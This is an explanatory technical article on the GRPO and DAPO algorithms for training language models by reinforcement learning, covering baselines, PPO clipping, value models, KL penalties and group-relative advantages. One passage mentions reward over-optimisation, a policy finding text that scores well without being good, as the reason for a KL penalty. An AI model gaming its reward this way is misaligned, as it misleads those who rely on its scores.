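# GRPO and DAPO: training language models by reinforcement learning without a value model

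## Background: policy gradients, PPO and its value model

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train language models to reason, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced DAPO in March 2025, in a paper also called *DAPO*. Both modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm developed at OpenAI. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard method for tuning chatbots to human preferences.

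PPO trains the language model together with a second network, the value model (or critic), which predicts how good the finished answer will be from the part written so far. GRPO and DAPO keep most of PPO but drop the value model, and instead score each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Their formulas and several of their problems come directly from PPO.

### Writing as a sequence of actions

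A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats such a model as a *policy*, a rule that picks actions at random with set probabilities. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens already written, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. A *response* $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is one complete answer, and the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, produces it with probability

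$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Every token earns a reward of zero except the one that ends the response, which earns the score $R(x,y)$ of the whole response (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). In reasoning tasks, the score is usually a *verifiable reward*, the result of an automatic check of the final answer. *DAPO* gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and −1 for anything else. Many other systems use 1 and 0, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability of a correct answer. Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over prompts $x$ from a dataset and responses $y$ from the policy.

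### REINFORCE and the baseline

Nobody can compute $J$ by adding up all responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different responses of a thousand tokens. Sampling gets around this, thanks to the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. For a fixed prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

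The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each update adjusts the log-probability of every token in a response in proportion to the reward. The reward needs no derivative, so any program that outputs a number can supply it.

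The estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, an expected reward, from the actual one. It was part of the method from the start: Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out that the "offset reinforcement" in the phrase behind the acronym REINFORCE is the baseline. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, because the extra term is

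$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument holds only if $b$ is independent of the response $y$ given the prompt. Han and Hu note that $b$ may still depend on *other* responses sampled for the same prompt, and the group methods use this fact.

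The baseline $b$ changes the variance of the gradient estimate. A single response contributes $(R-b)\nabla\log\pi$, whose mean does not depend on $b$, so the variance is smallest when $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2 \lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2]$ is smallest. If the gradient of the log-probability has about the same length for right and wrong responses, only $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$ matters, and the best baseline is the mean reward. On a prompt that the policy solves 80% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$ falls from 0.8 without a baseline to 0.16 with $b = 0.8$.

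The supposition does real work here. In general the best constant is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]},$$

a mean reward weighted by squared gradient length, and both *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) and *KL for a KL* (2026) derive a baseline of this weighted kind. A toy policy shows how far it can lie from the plain mean. Let there be only two possible responses, the right one with probability 0.8, and one weight that sets this probability through the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.2 for the right response and −0.8 for the wrong one. Without a baseline the estimate has variance 0.0064. With the mean reward as baseline it has 0.0576, nine times as much, and with $b^* = 0.2$ both responses yield exactly 0.16 and the variance vanishes. Language models have vastly more than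 two responses, and the squared gradient lengths are, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) remarks, typically expensive to compute, so in practice people use the mean reward. It usually helps, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Advantages and the value model

With one baseline per prompt, REINFORCE still treats every token of a response alike. A correct proof that wandered into an error and recovered gets the same push on the error as on the recovery. A finer scheme gives each token its own baseline. Write $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ for the text before token $t$. The *value* $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward if the policy carries on from there, $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected reward after it has also written $y_t$, and the *advantage*

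$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

measures how much better that token did than the policy's average continuation. Since $V(s_t)$ depends only on text that precedes $y_t$, the zero-expectation argument holds token by token.

When a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of ending up correct, and the advantage of a token is the change in that probability when the token is added. If the policy would finish correctly from some point 30% of the time, and 90% of the time once it has written the next line, that line has an advantage of 0.6. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated such changes on competition mathematics problems and found that most reasoning steps have little or no advantage. The best argument for token-level credit is that a few steps decide the outcome.

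The true value is unknown, so PPO trains a value model $V_\phi$ to approximate it. The value model is typically a copy of a pretrained language model with the output layer replaced by one that outputs a single number per token. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the reward that followed. Because the value depends on the policy, which keeps changing, PPO-style methods have to update the value model after every batch of responses (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

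There remains the matter of turning imperfect values into advantages. The standard answer is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise $\delta_t$, in which $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, and adds up the surprises that follow with shrinking weights:

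$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The value after the last token is zero. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $k$ tokens ahead by $\gamma^k$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which has little noise but contains all of the value model's error. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and leave the actual return minus $V_\phi(s_t)$, which is noisy but unbiased however bad the value model is. Schulman and colleagues stress that a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the values are perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only if they are wrong.

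Suppose a four-token response is correct and earns a reward of 1 at the end. If the predicted values before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\gamma = 1$, the surprises are 0.1, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. The first token's advantage is then 0.1 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.41 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Language-model training normally sets $\gamma = 1$ because the whole response matters, not how early the reward came. The choice of $\lambda = 0.95$ is a convention carried over from work on robots and Atari games.

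### Reusing old samples: PPO

Generating long responses is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, where REINFORCE takes only one. After the first step, the policy being updated differs from the one that generated the responses. Training is then *off-policy*, meaning that it learns from responses sampled by an earlier or numerically different version of the policy. Lambert names two common causes, repeated steps on one batch and asynchronous systems in which the sampling software uses older weights than the ones being trained. Han and Hu add a third, the *training-inference mismatch*. Sampling and training usually run on separate software, and the two programs can compute different token probabilities from identical weights.

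To correct for the difference, PPO weights each token by its *probability ratio*,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that did the sampling. The correction is partial. It adjusts for how likely the new policy is to choose this token at this point, but the texts $s_t$ still occur as often as the old policy produced them. Maximising the weighted advantages therefore improves the true objective only while the two policies stay close, inside what the literature calls a *trust region*.

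The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. A shift from 50/50 to 60/40 between two tokens has a divergence of about 0.02. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), put an explicit limit on this quantity at each update, at the price of a complicated optimisation step. PPO replaces the limit with a simpler objective, which it maximises by ordinary gradient ascent:

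$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

*Clipping* removes a token's gradient once its ratio has passed a set bound in the direction the update favours. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient after its probability has risen by more than a fifth. This removes the incentive to move beyond the region where the old samples are a reliable guide. The minimum in the objective preserves the gradient for tokens whose ratios have moved in the wrong direction. Clipping is a heuristic that does not guarantee the ratio stays within the bound, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further.

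Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The objective without clipping averaged −0.39. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best variant that penalised KL divergence instead. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The default of 0.2 in language-model training rests on no stronger evidence than these tests. DAPO later changed the value on one side of the clipping range.

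The objective often includes two more terms. One is a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's next-token distribution, $H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Entropy is 0.69 when the policy chooses evenly between two tokens and 0.06 when it picks one of them 99% of the time. A policy with too little entropy stops trying alternatives. *DAPO* reports this *entropy collapse* early in its PPO and GRPO runs, where some prompts produced nearly identical responses. The other term penalises KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so that tuning on human preferences does not damage the model's general abilities. *DAPO* drops this penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

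### The trouble with the value model

The most obvious objection to the value model is that it is typically as large as the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that it doubles memory use. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues count 112 gigabytes for the value model and its optimizer. Each batch also requires an extra pass to predict the values and another to train the value model.

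Learning is harder than storage. A response of several thousand tokens comes with one reward, and with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ that same number is the training target at every token. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show what this does to the loss. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$ on a response with reward $R$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

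The second term penalises the value model for any variation in its predictions within a response. On a correct response, predictions of 0.2 and then 0.8 give a mean squared error of 0.34, while a flat 0.5 gives 0.25, even if the policy made a breakthrough in between. With enough data the penalty would not matter, since squared error is still smallest when each prediction equals the true probability of success from that prefix, the fixed point that *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes. But most long prefixes occur only once in training, so the value model must generalise, and in practice its predictions flatten. In runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Li and colleagues estimated true values by sampling many continuations from intermediate points. Those values often jumped between neighbouring steps where the value model's predictions barely changed. The flattening also appeared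 in a simple maze game, where it grew worse as the maze got larger.

Kazemnejad and colleagues had found much the same two years earlier, using 256 continuations per step to estimate the true value. The value model's predictions were within 0.05 of that estimate at most 65% of the time, and they got worse later in the response. When its predictions were used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Yet it scored well on the usual summary statistic, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. A value model can evidently do this by separating easy prompts from hard ones, without identifying which step of a solution mattered.

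These errors carry over into every advantage, because advantages are computed from the value model's predictions. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced one such failure to the common practice of starting the value model from a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. Such a network tends to give low scores to text that breaks off early, so predicted values rose as a response went on, whatever its quality. Each increase counted as a positive surprise, and early tokens, which had more increases ahead of them, got the largest false advantages. As a result, PPO favoured early tokens, responses became shorter, and accuracy fell from the start of training.

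The usual $\lambda = 0.95$ makes matters worse on long responses. *VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance paper, calculates that the reward reaches a token 100 places before the end with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. DAPO's runs allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and over most of a response that long the value model would be learning from its own guesses. Yuan and colleagues fixed both faults by training the value model in advance on responses from a fixed policy and by using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets. Neither fault is therefore inherent in PPO, but both are easy to run into and take a lot of work to diagnose.

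Many researchers concluded that the value model did not help enough to justify training it. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that pretraining has already made competent, and reported that plain REINFORCE beat it in tuning on human feedback. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), practitioners turned to methods without a value model because an accurate one is difficult to train and requires a lot of compute. *Unlocking the Critic* notes that recent reasoning systems do not use a value network. These systems need another way to estimate the expected reward for a prompt, and averaging the scores of several responses to it takes the least compute of the available options.

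## The group average as a baseline

GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline for each one. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics.

### The algorithm and its first run

One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ and draw a batch of prompts.
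2. For each prompt $x$, sample a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the frozen copy.
3. Score every response, which gives the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
4. Turn each reward into an advantage and assign it to every token of its response.
5. Take one or more gradient steps on the objective below, discard the responses and start again.

The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

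$$\mu = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(R_1-\mu)^2 + \dots + (R_G-\mu)^2}{G}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If one of four responses is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.43$. Every token of the right response gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. The objective to maximise is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\Big], \qquad \ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}.$$

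The minimum is PPO's clipped term, with the new advantage replacing the value model's. The factor $1/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, gives each response the same weight regardless of length. The term $\beta k_{i,t}$ penalizes KL divergence from the reference model, which is the frozen starting model. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) classify GRPO as a change only to the reward side of PPO, since the probability ratio and the clipping rule are unchanged.

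Shao and colleagues started the original run from a model already tuned on worked solutions and used about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They sampled 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training data.

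This run differs in two ways from what people now associate with GRPO. It used a learned reward model to score answers, whereas later reasoning systems mostly check the final answer automatically. It also took only one gradient step per sampled batch. At that step the policy is still the same as the one that generated the samples, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The run therefore tested the group baseline but hardly tested the clipped objective. It also only compared one model before and after training, so it doesn't show how PPO would have done on the same questions.

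### The KL penalty and why many recipes drop it

PPO for human feedback subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each token, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The penalty then passes through the advantage. Shao and colleagues put it directly into the loss, to keep the calculation of the advantage simple. For a sampled token, let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Their estimate of the divergence, known as K3, is

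$$k = u - \log u - 1.$$

Over tokens sampled from the policy, $u$ averages $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$. So $u - 1$ averages zero, $-\log u$ averages the KL divergence, and their sum, K3, also averages the KL divergence. K3 is never negative, and it is less noisy than $-\log u$ alone, which is called K1. For example, if the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5, then K1 is 0.18 for the first token and −0.22 for the second, while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.020, the true divergence.

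Training uses the gradient, though, and an estimator with the right mean can have the wrong gradient. Differentiating K3 for a sampled token gives $(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whereas the gradient of the divergence itself weights the same vector by $-\log u$. The two weights are nearly equal when $u$ is close to 1, but for a token that the policy has made 100 times less likely than the reference model does, K3's weight is −99 and the correct one is −4.6. DeepSeek's report on its later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), attributes noisy updates and unstable training to K3's unbounded weights. DeepSeek therefore multiplies K3 by the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. Averaged over tokens from the old policy, the product equals $\sum \pi_\theta k$, where $k$ is K3's value for each token. This sum equals the divergence for all values of the model's parameters, so its gradient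 is also correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead keeps K3's value but substitutes the gradient of another estimator, K2, which is unbiased as long as the samples come from the current policy.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the choice in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples at every step, and tried each estimator in each place.

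| Estimator | Added to | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | unstable at several settings |
| K3 | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 (GRPO's choice) | loss | that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$, token by token | stable |

GRPO's penalty works tolerably well despite its biased gradient because, as the last row shows, it still pulls the policy towards the reference model, though by a different measure of distance. The other stable choice, K1 in the reward, worked better. With $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's scores were a relative 6% higher with K1 in the reward than with GRPO's penalty on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on university physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model the gains were 16% and 4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of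 practical lessons, accordingly recommends putting the penalty in the reward. A smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy in both stable configurations, and the smallest that Shah and colleagues used in these runs was still above DeepSeekMath's 0.04.

Many recipes go further and set $\beta$ to zero. DAPO did so because training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. The same argument is stronger for *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trained a model to answer some questions at once and to stop reasoning early on others. The starting model rarely did either, so a penalty for moving away from it would have discouraged the intended behavior. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) set $\beta$ to zero because two H100 processors could not hold the policy and the reference model together.

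The need for a penalty also depends on the kind of reward. PPO's penalty was meant to stop the policy from over-optimising a reward model, that is, from finding text that scores well without being good. An automatic check of a final answer is harder to exploit, so the penalty is less necessary. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends different penalty strengths for different domains, and a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

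These arguments all concern a KL penalty that pulls the model towards its starting point. A KL penalty can also stabilize training on old samples, where dropping it is riskier. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles with highly asynchronous sampling. Runs without a penalty were unstable, and a $\beta$ of only 0.005 was enough to stabilize them. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which GRPO without its penalty got worse over training when the only reward came at the end. The penalty in those experiments measured divergence from the policy that had sampled the batch, so it was a kind of trust region, and its success is not a reason to tie a model to its starting point.

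### The group mean is a leave-one-out mean in disguise

The group mean seems to break the rule that a baseline must be independent of the response it judges, because $\mu$ includes $R_i$ itself. The safe alternative is to judge each response against the mean of the *others*,

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j,$$

a method called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof that the two baselines are equivalent. The total reward of the group is $R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so $\mu = \frac{1}{G}\big(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)$, and therefore

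$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Including a response in its own baseline only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1/3, and the mean-centred ones are 0.75 and −0.25, so the factor is 0.75. It is 0.5 for groups of two and 0.98 for groups of 64, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. Only the division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, changes what GRPO optimises. *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits this division and defines the advantage as reward minus group mean.

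Other methods without a value model get the baseline in different ways. Shen and colleagues list ReMax, which subtracts the reward of one extra response generated by always choosing the most likely token, and REINFORCE++, which uses one global baseline instead of a separate one for each prompt.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that the mean of a small group can be a biased baseline. Among groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the mean tends to overestimate the policy's chance of success on hard prompts and underestimate it on easy ones. With four responses and a true success probability of 0.1, the mean of such mixed groups averages 0.29. This biases individual advantages, but if they are mean-centred, it does not change the direction of a prompt's expected gradient. Groups whose rewards are all equal contribute zero gradient, so discarding them only divides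 the prompt's expected gradient by the probability of a mixed group, which is 0.34 in this example. A trainer that discards these groups therefore changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

### How close it comes to an ideal baseline

Unbiasedness is a low bar, because a baseline of zero clears it too. What matters is how much noise the group mean removes compared with the best that any baseline could do. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, answer this by rewriting the gradient estimate. Let $z_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. Substituting the leave-one-out baseline and collecting terms gives

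$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i z_i\,(R_i - b_i) = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_i - z_j)(R_i - R_j).$$

This is an average over all pairs in the group. Pairs with equal rewards drop out, and every other pair pushes the policy from the worse response towards the better one. Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and a theory from the 1940s splits its error into uncorrelated parts. Zhou and colleagues compare the estimate with that of an *oracle*, an imaginary algorithm that uses the true expected reward for the prompt as its baseline. The mean squared error of the group method is

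$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g} - \nabla J \rVert^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{oracle}}}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2}{G^2}\right).$$

The first term equals the oracle's error. The second is the error added by estimating the baseline, and it shrinks faster than the first as the group grows.

A rough calculation shows how little accuracy is lost by estimating the baseline from the group. If a single reward has variance $s^2$, the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards has variance $s^2/(G-1)$. Using that mean in place of the true value raises the average squared advantage from $s^2$ to $s^2 \cdot G/(G-1)$. When gradient lengths are unrelated to rewards and noise dominates, the error of the gradient grows in about the same proportion. It doubles for pairs, but rises by only 14% for groups of 8 and by under 2% for groups of 64. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar pattern on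 500 arithmetic problems with three versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The group estimate was close to the oracle at $G = 8$ and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64. The estimate without any baseline was the worst throughout.

The error formula assumes little more than bounded rewards. The stronger claim, that for large groups no baseline depending only on the prompt does better, also assumes that the squared length of $z$ is uncorrelated with the reward. This assumption fails for the two-response policy of the previous section, where the mean reward was a bad baseline. Zhou and colleagues leave the division by $\sigma$, the probability ratios and the KL penalty out of the main analysis and treat them in a supplement. The most important limitation for the comparison with PPO is that the oracle uses only the value of the prompt, so the theorem does not cover a perfect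 value model, which would give the value at every token.

Zhou and colleagues extend the result from the gradient to the trained policy under stronger assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the gradient is always large when the policy is far from the best attainable one. This is doubtful for hard prompts, because a policy that almost never solves a problem is far from optimal on it but has almost no gradient there.

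The analysis also gives a rule for choosing the group size $G$. With $B$ prompts per batch, the error has the form $c_1/B + c_2/(BG) + c_3/(BG^2)$. If the total number of responses $BG$ is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and the best group size is $G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ regardless of that total. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per step and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, groups of 32 did best at nearly every checkpoint, but with five runs per setting most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model gave accuracies between 74.9% and 78.2% for group sizes from 4 to 128, with no clear trend. In practice, accuracy changes little near the best group size, and the formula for $G^*$ has little support so far.

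### One advantage for every token

The group mean estimates the value at the start of the response. In generalized advantage estimation, mean-centred GRPO corresponds to setting $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and using this estimate as the value at every token. In the earlier example, a correct four-token response had predicted values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO would give its tokens advantages of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, while mean-centring with a group mean of 0.5 gives each token 0.5.

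Giving every step in a response the same advantage can penalize correct steps in a wrong answer. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and three of four responses get the first one right, but only one of these also gets the second. Before division by $\sigma$, the advantages are 0.75 for the successful response and −0.25 for each of the others, so two of the three correct first steps are penalized. Summed over the group, the correct first step still gets 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the wrong first step gets −0.25. Because the estimate is unbiased, the undeserved penalties cancel on average. But in long solutions hardly any two responses share a step word for word, so the penalties have to cancel through the shared weights and over many samples. Until they do, the unearned credit and blame are noise. Shen and colleagues count this among GRPO's main weaknesses, since one number per response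 can be too coarse to identify the steps that decided the outcome.

Shao and colleagues' *process supervision* variant restores some credit to individual steps. A second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step, and the trainer normalises these scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response. This method requires training another network, whose scores may be wrong. The other way to assign credit within a response is to use a learned value model.

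### When the reward depends on the group

The argument for the group baseline holds only if the rewards of the other responses do not depend on the response being scored. This is true when rewards come from checking the final answer, but not when they include a diversity bonus, which rewards a response for differing from the others in its group. With such a bonus, changing one response changes the rewards of the other responses, which are used to compute its baseline.

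Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what happens then. For a response $y$, let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect for itself and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other members of its group can expect, given that $y$ is among them. Up to a positive constant, the expected update is

$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

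Raising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = 1$, because the average includes a response's effect on the others' rewards. A baseline unrelated to the group gives $\alpha = 0$. The leave-one-out mean subtracts the others' rewards with weight $1/(G-1)$, so GRPO has $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$, which has the wrong sign. A response therefore gets a larger advantage if it lowers the others' rewards. With ordinary rewards, where one response doesn't affect another's reward, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is constant and doesn't change the expected gradient, so the usual theory holds.

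Consider a bonus that depends on pairs, such as the average distance from a response to the others. Each response affects its own bonus and its neighbours' bonuses equally, so the bonus enters the update with weight $1 + \alpha$. That is 2 for the true gradient and $(G-2)/(G-1)$ for GRPO. The fraction that survives,

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

is 0 for pairs, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. The case of pairs is easy to check by hand. Let the reward be $q(1 + 2d)$, where $q$ is a response's quality and $d$ its distance from the other. Two different answers of quality 0.8 with $d = 1$ earn 2.4 each. Two copies of the same answer earn 0.8 each. In both cases the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so GRPO cannot favour the diverse pair.

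Gao and colleagues tested the theory on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In one task the model had to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country, so that its answers would reproduce the real distribution of opinion. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.197. GRPO with groups of two raised the error to 0.491, as the model came to give the majority answer to nearly every question. Training without a group baseline lowered it to 0.131. With groups of four and eight, GRPO's error was still about 0.18, which agrees with the prediction that more samples cannot remove the bias.

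The correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's mean reward, multiplied by the group size. For pairwise rewards, this takes only arithmetic on distances already computed for the reward. Team-GRPO brought the survey error to between 0.074 and 0.081 at all three group sizes. The second task was open-ended writing, with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. GRPO with pairs cut the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. GRPO did better for someone who wants only one good answer per prompt, since the average quality of the first sample was 9.04, compared with 8.51 under Team-GRPO.

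The problem is sometimes mild or easy to fix. If a group shares one unit of reward equally among its correct members, GRPO reaches the same optimum as Team-GRPO. If the reward includes an added symmetric pairwise bonus, multiplying the bonus's coefficient by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$, where $G$ is the group size, restores the correct expected update. This factor is 3 for groups of four. No coefficient works for groups of two, or for groups of any size when the reward multiplies quality by diversity. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help either; on the survey task with groups of two, it left the error at 0.508.

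## Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each centred reward by $\sigma$. This step, called *standard-deviation normalisation*, is the one that changes what the algorithm optimises. When rewards are 0 or 1, the size of the effect depends only on the number of correct responses in the group.

### One group, with and without the division

In a group of eight with one correct response, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.331. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.38. With four correct responses, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. In general, $k$ correct responses out of $G$ give $\mu = k/G$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$.

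Only one response in the group gets the +2.65, and the policy moves by the average over all eight. The +2.65 alone therefore doesn't show that GRPO learns most from prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solves. *What Broke & Why*, for instance, says that the formula puts most emphasis on these prompts and very little on contested ones.

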